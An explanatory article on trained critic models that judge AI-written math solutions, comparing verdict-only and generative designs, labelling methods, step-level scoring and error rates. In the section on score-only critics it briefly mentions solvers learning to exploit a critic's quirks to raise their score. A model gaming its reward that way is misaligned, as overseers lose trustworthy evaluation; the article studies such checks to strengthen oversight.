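# Trained critic models for checking AI solutions: verdict-only and generative designs, and what each can and cannot catch

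## What a critic judges and how its judgments are scored

A trained critic is a language model trained to judge whether a solution written by another model, the solver, is correct. Developers use critics to choose among several solutions to the same problem and to supply the reward when training a solver. They also hope critics can help people check work they could not have done themselves. Most of the research concerns mathematics.

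A critic's verdict is its judgment, sometimes given as a score, of whether a solution or one of its steps is correct. Verdict-only critics (called "discriminative verifiers" in papers) return a score without writing any reasoning. Generative critics (called "generative verifiers" or "generative reward models") write out a check of the solution before giving the verdict. A critique is the written account of what is wrong, where, and why.

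### Four tasks

Suppose a solver gets this problem: a rectangle has a perimeter of 16 cm and an area of 16 square centimetres, so how long are its sides? The solver writes:

1. The perimeter is 16, so the length and the width add up to 8.
2. The perimeter and the area are the same number, which happens only in a square.
3. So the length and the width are equal, and each side is 4 cm.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false. For a 3 by 6 rectangle, which has a perimeter of 18 and an area of 18, the same three steps would give sides of 4.5 and an area of 20.25.

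A critic could do four separate things with this solution. It could decide whether the solution is correct, locate the error at step 2, explain the error using only the 3-by-6 rectangle, and suggest a repair. The repair is to show that the square of the difference between the sides is 8² − 4 × 16 = 0, so the sides are in fact equal and step 3 is justified.

A model that is good at locating errors is not necessarily good at repairing them. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located errors in incorrect solutions and wrote a minimal replacement for each step it thought repairable. GPT-6.1 Sol then audited 48 of the flagged places. It confirmed 42 as real errors but approved only 33 of the 42 accompanying repairs. The sample is small and the auditor was itself a model, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

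*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that errors are hard to locate because a false step can look plausible when a critic reaches it and become suspicious only once its consequences appear. In the 18-and-18 version of the rectangle problem, the contradiction appears when someone multiplies 4.5 by 4.5, well after the step that caused it. The earliest error may also be trivial. For that reason, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had expert annotators read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

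### Outcome labels and process labels

To train or test a critic, developers need solutions whose correctness they already know. An outcome label applies to a whole solution and usually records whether its final answer matches the known answer. A process label marks whether a single step is correct, or identifies the first wrong step. The rectangle solution has the outcome label "correct" and a process label that marks step 2 as wrong.

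Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can compare two answers. Process labels are harder, and Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe two ways to get them. Experts can read every step, which is expensive in advanced mathematics. Alternatively, a program can have the solver continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the known answer, assuming that a good step usually leads there. This count can be misleading. In the rectangle example, a solver that continues from the false step 2 will reach 4 cm nearly every time, so that step gets a high score.

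*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning into six kinds. The solutions came from a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers. In the most common kind, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another kind relied on numerical luck, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In a "miracle step", the right expression appears after a derivation that does not lead to it. The rectangle solution would fall under the paper's "unverified assumptions" category.

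Larger models of that year also reached right answers through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which every right answer they had from the small model rested on invalid reasoning, and gave them to leading systems. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through invalid reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through invalid reasoning. Because the problems were chosen for producing this failure, and newer models have since replaced both systems, these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens on ordinary problems today.

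Not every disagreement between the labels is serious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 chains of reasoning that reached the correct answer but contained an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. A critic trained on labels that mark any wrong step therefore learns a different judgment from one trained on labels that mark whether the reasoning establishes its answer.

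### How developers train a critic

Papers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for asking a general-purpose model whether a solution is right. *SymDiag* (2026) lists the usual objections that such judgments are inconsistent and can favour fluent reasoning with a logical flaw in it. A trained critic often starts from the same sort of model but has been trained further on judging.

Training can considerably improve a critic's judgments. On 94 proofs held out of training, Kong and colleagues' trained critic accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, only prompted to judge, accepted 63.2% and rejected 80.0%. The trained critic, a much smaller model, therefore caught slightly fewer invalid proofs but wrongly rejected far fewer valid ones. The comparison somewhat favours the trained critic, because its training data had the same kind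 of proofs and expert annotation as the test set.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples. For a generative critic, each example pairs a problem and a solution with a good critique, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that critique more probable. Formally, training maximizes the sum of log Pr(y | x) over pairs of inputs x and desired outputs y. For a verdict-only critic, the desired output is just the label, and developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the solution into a number.

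Learning from preferences requires only comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two critiques or two solutions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for such choices, the probability that a beats b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the scores that the model assigns. Scores of 3 and 1 imply that a wins 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a high score alone does not mean that a solution is correct. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) names direct preference optimization as the representative method for teaching reasoning from preferences. This method uses the pairs to adjust the model that writes the text, without a separate scoring model.

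During reinforcement learning, the critic writes several checks of the same solution, and a program rewards those whose verdicts match the known label. Training then makes the rewarded text more probable. Nobody has to write an example critique or compare two critiques.

Reinforcement learning has its own, older use of the word "critic", which causes some confusion. In actor-critic methods the actor is the model in training, and the critic is a value function V(s), which predicts how much reward the actor will collect from state s onward. As Xiao and Zhu explain, training compares that prediction with what happens next:

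A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. If A is positive, the last action turned out better than predicted, and training makes it more likely. A value function predicts reward, not validity. If the reward depends on the final answer, a good value function would return a high number right after step 2 of the rectangle solution, because the solution goes on to reach the correct answer.

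### Why a proof checker does not replace a critic

Some mathematics can be checked much more strictly with Lean, a proof assistant. An author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic. The kernel needs no training, and it applies the same rules however long or persuasive the proof is.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a textbook theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version is false because it omits the condition that the set is nonempty, and an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. Another version states, in effect, that for every point there is some point where the function's value is at least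 as large. This is trivially true, because one can choose the same point both times, and Lean would certify a proof of it.

Such mismatches are common. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation agent whose Lean code compiled for 87.2% of 227 university-level statements, but only 57.7% both compiled and kept their meaning according to two model judges. People who reviewed the rejected translations confirmed that most of that gap came from real errors. Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, acting as one of the judges, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had made itself in one attempt.

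Published test sets also have this problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audits five widely used collections of Lean problems and certifies 398 defects by machine, including statements that are false or empty. People therefore still read the statements themselves. For the proof in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), the team and an author of the original mathematics checked the top-level theorem and its definitions by hand.

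A critic works on ordinary mathematical prose, which covers the many solutions that nobody has formalized. The price is that it makes mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

One common use of a critic is best-of-N, in which the solver writes N solutions and the system keeps the one the critic scores highest. An alternative is to take the majority answer (called "self-consistency" in papers), which is the final answer that appears most often among the samples. Suppose three of five solutions end in 12 and two end in 15. The majority answer is 12, but best-of-N returns 15 if the critic gives its top score to a solution that ends in 15. Counting answers doesn't require a critic, so a critic is worth using only if it does better than the majority answer. Majority answers usually can't be used for proofs, because most proofs have no final answer to count.

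A critic makes a false acceptance when it passes an invalid solution and a false rejection when it fails a valid one. Both errors occurred in a single run of the agent system in *ProofCouncil* (2026). Its critic accepted a solution that relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. On another problem, it rejected a solution at every stage, though human referees judged that solution correct, needing only minor revisions.

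Papers use "false positive" to mean different things. Kong and colleagues use it for an invalid proof that the critic accepts. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses it for a valid proof that the checker rejects. Mang and colleagues use it for a right answer reached by invalid reasoning, whether or not any critic has checked it.

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on valid solutions, a, and its accuracy on invalid ones, b, or 2ab / (a + b). Kong and colleagues measured accuracies of 95.2% on valid proofs and 38.7% on invalid ones for two general models prompted to judge advanced proofs. A critic with these accuracies has a balanced F1 of 2 × 95.2 × 38.7 / (95.2 + 38.7) = 55.0, while the ordinary average is 67. A balanced F1 of 55.0 is poor, since a coin toss scores 50 on both measures. A critic that accepts everything also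 has an ordinary average of 50, but its balanced F1 is zero.

Even so, balanced F1 does not tell a user how far to trust an accepted proof. That also depends on the base rate, the share of valid proofs in the pool. Here is the same critic on 1,000 proofs:

| Pool | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 valid, 500 invalid | 476 | about 307 | 61% |
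| 100 valid, 900 invalid | about 95 | about 552 | 15% |

The critic is equally good in both rows. It accepts 61.3% of invalid proofs in each, but the second row has many more invalid proofs.

Pools with few valid solutions are realistic when solvers attempt open problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a partly automated screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct. If the critic in the table had the same two rates on those 200, about 42% of the solutions it accepted would be correct, compared with 32% without a critic.

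Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable as the share of valid proofs rises. When a tenth of the pool is valid, about 99% of the proofs this critic rejects are invalid. When nine tenths are valid, it rejects about 43 valid proofs and 39 invalid ones per thousand, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their Lean translations. Their judges had rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review by newer models with access to Lean found translation errors in only four. If solvers improve and the critic does not, a growing share of its rejections will be wrong.

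## Critics that return only a score

A verdict-only critic is usually a language model with a different output layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. These layers produce a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about the text so far. When the model writes, its output layer turns the latest hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To make a critic, developers replace this output layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number.

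*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the default version. The model reads the problem and the solution once, as one text, and writes nothing. The new layer takes the hidden state h at the last token, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

s = w · h + b

A score s can be any number. To get a probability, developers apply the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), which turns a score of 2 into 0.88 and a score of −2 into 0.12.

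Some developers keep the original output layer and use the probability of a reserved token as the score. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained their critic to predict one of two such tokens, meaning "has potential" and "no potential". A critic of this sort is verdict-only, since it writes no reasoning before the token, but *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls it "generative" because its verdict is a predicted token.

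### Two ways to train the score

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the critic's scores fit the labels. With outcome labels, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The loss is small when the critic's probability is close to y and large when the critic is confident and wrong. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is not. At 0.99, the loss for an incorrect solution rises to 4.61. If 70% of the solutions that look alike to the critic are correct, the loss is lowest when it gives them all 0.7. A well-trained critic's score can therefore be read as the probability that a solution is correct, provided the solution is like those in its training data.

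The alternative is a ranking loss, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model of choices between pairs:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_w)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, r_c is the score of the preferred solution, and r_w is the score of the other one. The loss shrinks as r_c rises further above r_w. It is 0.13 when r_c is 3 and r_w is 1, but 2.13 when the critic gets the order wrong and swaps those scores. Developers can build each pair from one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, so that the critic learns to score correct solutions higher.

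A ranking loss trains a critic to order solutions to the same problem, which is enough for best-of-N selection. To accept or reject a single solution, a user also has to pick a score threshold. Because the loss never compares solutions to different problems, a threshold that works on one problem may fail on another.

### The GSM8K critics of 2021

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied the design to GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems. Their solvers and critics were versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters.

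"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" first fine-tuned a solver on about 7,500 training problems, stopping after two passes because further training made its solutions too similar. The solver then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. The critic trained on these labelled solutions for one pass. For each test problem, the solver wrote 100 new solutions, and the one the critic scored highest became the answer (best-of-N).

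By default the critic gave a score after every token, and the target at each token was the label of the whole solution. If a solution went wrong in its third line, the tokens in the two sound lines before it were also labeled "incorrect". In effect the critic learned a value function, a running estimate of whether the solution would end in the right answer. This was harder to learn than a single score at the end, and the token-level critic improved more slowly at first. But the critic that scored only at the end soon overfitted to peculiarities of its training solutions, and the token-level critic overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring throughout helps a critic learn to assess the reasoning instead of memorizing final answers. However, when they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the end-only critic did about as well, so the advantage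 of scoring every token seems less fundamental.

The critic also continued training on next-token prediction over solutions while it learned to score them. This auxiliary objective improved its choices, presumably because a model trained to predict solution text can tell solutions apart more easily.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver that wrote 100 solutions per problem, paired with a critic of the same size, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver that wrote one. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a thirtyfold increase in model size. Some of it may come from the extra attempts, which can also be used without a critic by taking the most common answer. The critic did not help when there were few training problems.

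Two other results raised doubts about what the critics had learned. A large solver with a small critic did much better than a small solver with a large critic, and even a critic much smaller than its solver was useful. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that critics often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". With the smaller models, accuracy also rose with the number of solutions per problem up to about 400, then fell. They attributed the fall to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the critic scores highly.

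GSM8K has since become too easy to show much about how well a critic helps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got 96.7% of the problems right without a critic by taking the majority answer from eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues found that a small critic choosing among a large solver's solutions did worse than the tougher baseline of taking the majority answer.

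### Scoring every step

An outcome label records that a solution failed but not where it went wrong. Step-level critics, called "process reward models" (PRMs), are trained on process labels and give a score at the end of each step. The loss is usually binary cross-entropy again, summed over the steps.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K, as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly gave labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current critic. The critic must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulated experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6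 times as data-efficient.

Training used labels only up to the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. In the rectangle solution, for example, step 3 does follow from step 2, but step 2 is false. The convention also gives the scores a neat interpretation. If r_t is the critic's probability that step t is correct given the steps before it, the probability that the first error is at step j is

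r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j)

Suppose a three-step solution gets scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Then the probability that the first error is at step 1 is 10%, at step 2 18% and at step 3 50%, and the probability of no error is 22%. Maximizing the log probability of the labelled position is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy over the steps up to and including the first error.

The solver, a fine-tuned GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the step-level critic scored highest had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. This was well ahead of a critic trained on outcome labels, which did only slightly better than the majority answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-level critic reached 72.9%, the outcome-trained critic 63.8% and the majority answer 61.3%.

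The two critics had trained on different solutions, so the labels might not explain the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small critics on identical solutions, using the large step-level critic in place of human labellers. The small critics trained on step labels did better at every data size. This comparison better isolates the effect of the labels, although it depends on a model's labels.

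Even the large critic missed errors that sound reasonable. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solver counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and the critic missed this error. Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice sent, and he can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6.

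In later work, critics trained on human step labels have not always beaten the majority answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions by a newer solver. Averaged over seven test sets, the critic's choices were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the majority answer. This shows that the advantage depends on the setting, but it doesn't refute the 2023 result, because the solver, the critic's size and the number of solutions all differed.

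### Labels made by continuing the solution

Wang and colleagues labelled each step without human annotators by having a model continue the solution from that step several times. A step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose five people each buy a £12 ticket and the group gets 25% off. The correct total is £45. A solver writes:

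1. Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60.
2. The discount is 25% of 60, which is 20.
3. The group pays 60 − 20 = 40.

The discount should be 15, so step 2 is wrong. Imagine that a model continues eight times from each step, with these results:

| Continued from | Reach 45 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0 |

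Two continuations from step 2 corrected the mistake, so the hard labels mark step 2 as correct and step 3 as the first error, even though the subtraction in step 3 is right. The soft label of 0.25 for step 2 suggests an error there, but a correct step in a problem that is difficult for the model could just as easily get the same label.

This ambiguity is the main source of noise. If the model reaches the known answer from a given step 10% of the time, the chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A correct step would therefore have a 43% chance of being labelled wrong, and an incorrect step from which the model sometimes recovers would have a 57% chance of being labelled correct. More continuations reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second. The incorrect step would pass 34% of the time with four continuations and 81% with sixteen. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues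 checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels were right for 86% of the steps with four continuations and became less accurate as the number grew. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more continuations, but critics trained on either kind performed about equally well.

The labels were useful even if they were noisy. Critics trained on these labels beat the majority answer by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the solver, when choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH problem.

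Zhang and colleagues see a deeper problem: continuation labels measure future success, whereas a step is correct or incorrect whatever happens next. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) likewise treats training on these labels as essentially training a value function. The difference is easy to miss in best-of-N tests, which also count only final answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a critic trained on 860,000 solutions with continuation labels chose slightly better among eight solutions than one trained on human labels, but did much worse on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step.

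They then had a 72-billion-parameter model check every step as well, and kept only the solutions where it and the continuations agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of them. A critic trained on this smaller set located errors much better than one trained on continuation labels alone, and about as well as one trained on the checking model's labels for the full set. Their final 7-billion-parameter critic, trained on a larger filtered set, beat majority voting on all seven test sets, averaging 67.6% against 66.2%. Choosing a correct solution whenever one was available would have scored 74.7%, so the critic achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

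### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and the method used to combine step scores can change which solution wins. Suppose solution A has four steps, scored 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99, and solution B has ten steps, each scored 0.94.

| Combined score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.58 | 0.54 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.94 | B |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.94 | B |
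| Last step | 0.99 | 0.94 | A |

The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product also disadvantages long solutions, since each extra step multiplies it by another number below 1. In practice, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between using the product (78.2%) and using the minimum step score (77.6%).

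Scores learned from continuations need to be combined differently, because each one already estimates the chance of reaching a right answer from that step. If that chance is 0.5 after each of three steps, the product of the scores is 0.125, although the chance of a right answer is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for such critics, while the product and the minimum suited critics trained on human or model-written labels. Using only the last score makes a step-level critic assess the outcome rather than the steps, and some critics had already shifted toward doing this. For four of the publicly available critics that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

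### How developers build and use them now

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to make labels easier to produce or more accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a training method designed to tolerate errors in continuation labels. With the same 128,000 training samples, the method raised average best-of-8 accuracy on four test sets from 71.5% to 75.9%. Zhang and colleagues' filtered critic, trained on 1.5 million samples, scored 76.1%.

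Other developers take step labels from a stronger model. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns systems that search for documents before answering, used labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The researchers annotated 50 examples themselves and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's step labels. The critic's scores then helped choose the pairs of better and worse actions used to train the system. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to another source of step labels, formal verification tools.

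A critic can also score steps without being trained on separate step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step scores from a critic trained on outcome labels and keeps updating the critic on the solver's new solutions. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds the eventual outcome to each step's label, so that the critic predicts both the step's correctness and the solution's future success. Such a critic may suit a search program choosing which unfinished solutions to continue better than a user who wants to know whether a step is valid.

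### What a single reading allows

Because the critic generates no text, it can score every step of a solution in one pass, which makes it practical to rank thousands of solutions. A single pass can also catch mathematical errors. Lightman and colleagues' critic flagged a solution that factored x⁴ + 4 as (x² + 2)(x² − 2), which equals x⁴ − 4.

A verdict-only critic does a fixed amount of computation on a given text. It applies the same layers to every token, whether the step is a trivial addition or a claim that would take a page to verify, and only some checks can be completed within those layers. The critic cannot write out its reasoning about a doubtful case, try a counterexample, or go back to an earlier line after noticing a contradiction. Running it again doesn't help, because it repeats the same calculation. A generative critic can do more computation by writing more.

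The score also comes without a reason, so an overseer who disagrees with it has no argument to examine. Token-level and step-level scores show roughly where the critic's estimate drops, and Cobbe and colleagues considered this a benefit of scoring every token. But when their critic gave a low score to a correct solution, they could only guess that the phrases "4 times" and "4 potatoes" in the problem had caused the error.

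Neither loss requires the score to depend on a solution's validity. If short solutions, or solutions with whole-number answers, are more often correct in the training data, a critic can lower its loss by favouring them. This shortcut works as long as new solutions resemble those in the training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that even a small rewording produces a token sequence the critic has probably never seen, which helps explain why scores can change considerably when the meaning does not. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver trained to raise the score can learn to exploit such quirks.

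A critic can also become too weak because the solver improves. When choosing among 256 solutions to MATH problems, Wang and colleagues' critic was initially more accurate than the majority answer, at 37.3% against 35.1%. After reinforcement learning improved the solver, the same critic reached 41.1% and the majority answer 42.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original critic was no longer good enough for the stronger solver.

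## Critics that write out a check before the verdict

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known early case for generative critics. Its critic, GenRM (short for "generative reward model"), was built from Gemma, Google's family of small open-weight models. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemma, but the experiments are still useful because they compare critics with and without a written check on the same solutions.

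### Three ways to score a solution

The experiments use three kinds of critic. One is the classifier, an ordinary verdict-only critic that converts a single number into a probability and is trained with binary cross-entropy.

The direct critic keeps the language model's original output layer. Its input ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and training makes "Yes" more probable after correct solutions and "No" more probable after incorrect ones. For a problem x, a solution y and the question I, the score is the probability of "Yes":

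r = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The paper counts the direct critic as generative, but this critic writes no reasoning, like the verdict-only critic in *Math-Shepherd*. It also computes its score in much the same way as the classifier. Once training has moved nearly all the probability onto "Yes" and "No", the score is the sigmoid of z_Yes − z_No, where each z is a word's logit, the output layer's value for that word before conversion to a probability.

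The generative critic ("GenRM-CoT" in the paper) receives the instruction C, "Let's verify step by step", writes a check v, and then answers the same question:

r = p(Yes | x, y, C, v, I)

The critic draws v at random from the checks it could write, so a second run may take a different route and end in a different score. Averaging the scores from K checks evens this out:

r_K = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, C, v₁, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, C, v_K, I)]

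If four checks give 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the solution's score is their average, 0.575. The paper calls this "majority voting", although an actual vote would be a tie here. Unless the paper states otherwise, K, the number of checks per solution, is 32.

Having a direct critic makes it possible to separate two effects. If it beats the classifier, the output format helps, and if the generative critic beats it in turn, writing helps. Neither comparison is perfectly clean. By default, the direct and generative critics also learned to write correct solutions, with the loss

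L = L_verify + λ L_solve

where λ was 1/4 for GSM8K. This improved the verdicts of both, much as next-token prediction had helped the critics of 2021, but too much solution-writing data made them worse.

### A discount and a straight line

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. How much does he save? The solution, slightly shortened, runs:

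1. The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8.
2. With Netflix, Tim pays 10 + 8 = 18.
3. He saves 60 − 18 = 42.

The solver ignored the word "each". Two services at $10 each cost $20, which the discount reduces to $16. Adding Netflix brings the total to $26, so Tim saves $34.

The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative critic checked it line by line, accepting the prices of cable and Netflix but marking the $8 as incorrect. It wrote that the two services cost 10 + 10 = 20, or 16 after the discount. Using 16, it got 26 and 34 where the solution had 18 and 42, and it answered "No". Its score, the probability of "Yes", averaged 0.0015 over 32 checks. The 32 scores add up to 0.048, so each was below 5%.

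The critic was much less sure about another problem, taken from MATH. A line has the equations x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t, and the solver must write it in the form y = mx + b. The solution correctly finds t = (x − 8)/2 and substitutes it:

y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2

Multiplying out gives 3x/2 − 12 − 1, so b is −13, but the solver wrote −23/2. The classifier scored the solution 0.827, and the generative critic scored it 0.438.

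The check that Zhang and colleagues print for this problem multiplies out the bracket, finds −13 and rejects the solution. Other checks must have missed the error, because the average score across all 32 was 0.438. If each check was almost certain either way, 14 of them accepted the solution. Someone who saw only the printed check would think the critic far more reliable on this problem than it was. Both critics had trained only on grade-school problems, which may explain the uncertainty.

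A written check can also keep a critic from rejecting a valid solution. In one example, the solver correctly calculates that a swimmer takes 54 minutes longer to cover three miles in warm water than in cold. The classifier scored this solution 0.245, while the generative critic scored it 0.996 in the 2025 conference version of *Generative Verifiers*.

### Where the training checks came from

The critic needed thousands of example checks to learn this behaviour. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model, wrote them for the GSM8K problems. It had also written the solutions it was checking.

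Asking a model to check solutions and keeping the checks whose verdicts match the outcome labels works badly alone, because there are only two possible verdicts and a worthless check has an even chance of giving the right one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave Gemini a reference, another solution to the same problem that reached the known answer. The prompt told Gemini to act as a math teacher and use this "Expected Answer" to find any wrong step. The researchers then discarded the checks with wrong verdicts. They also dropped a solution altogether unless more than half of its checks agreed with its label, since a label can be wrong when the answer-matching program fails, or misleading when bad reasoning leads to a right answer.

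The Gemma critic trained on the finished checks without the references, so its task was the same in training as in use. A 7-billion-parameter critic chose a right answer on 91.7% of GSM8K problems when the model that wrote its training checks had a reference, and on 87.8% when that model had none. Training on several checks of the same solution also worked better than training on one, perhaps because the critic was less likely to learn the mistakes of a single check.

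### Results on the same solutions

For GSM8K, each critic chose among 16 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. A single solution was right 73.0% of the time, and the generative critic's choice was right 93.4% of the time. On two string tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, the critic trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for longer lists. Having it choose among 32 solutions raised average accuracy from 5.0% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect critic would achieve.

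These gains are over having no critic, and the differences between the three designs are smaller. According to the conference version, the direct critic did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, and the generative critic did better than both. The output format therefore seems to matter little, and most of the improvement over the classifier came with the written checks.

The advantage also depended on how far the problems were from the training data. On GSM8K itself, the generative critic's lead was worth only about 1.2 times fewer solutions. The critics then judged solutions to 500 MATH problems without any training on that collection. Here the generative critic raised the share of right answers from 28.0% to 44.6%, beat the majority answer, and needed only about five solutions per problem to match the classifier's choice from 32. (Five solutions with 32 checks each require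 160 written checks, against 32 quick readings for the classifier, so fewer solutions need not mean less computing.)

Four sets of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam collection, again tested critics trained only on grade-school mathematics:

| Questions | Single solution | Classifier's choice | Generative critic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
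| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The generative critic beat the classifier on every set, and by more on the harder ones. But the classifier already achieved most of the gain over a single solution, and the last two sets have only about 100 questions each, so a three-point lead there is about three questions.

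### Why writing might help

The most basic argument for writing out a check is that it gives the critic more computation before the verdict. Each token the critic writes goes through all the model's layers, and that computation can build on everything written so far. A 200-token check therefore adds 200 sequential passes. Zhang and colleagues state the hypothesis in their conference slides: "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification".

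The results fit the hypothesis but do not isolate the effect of writing out a check, because the two kinds of critic also learned from different material. For each solution, the direct critic learned from a single word, while the generative critic learned from paragraphs written by a larger model that had seen a right answer. Some of the generative critic's advantage could come from this richer training, which can help even a critic that writes nothing when used. Math-Minos, for example, learns from written explanations but returns only a score. There is also evidence that writing out a check is not enough by itself. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to judge the GSM8K solutions, wrote 32 checks for each and still did worse than the smaller, trained Gemma critics.

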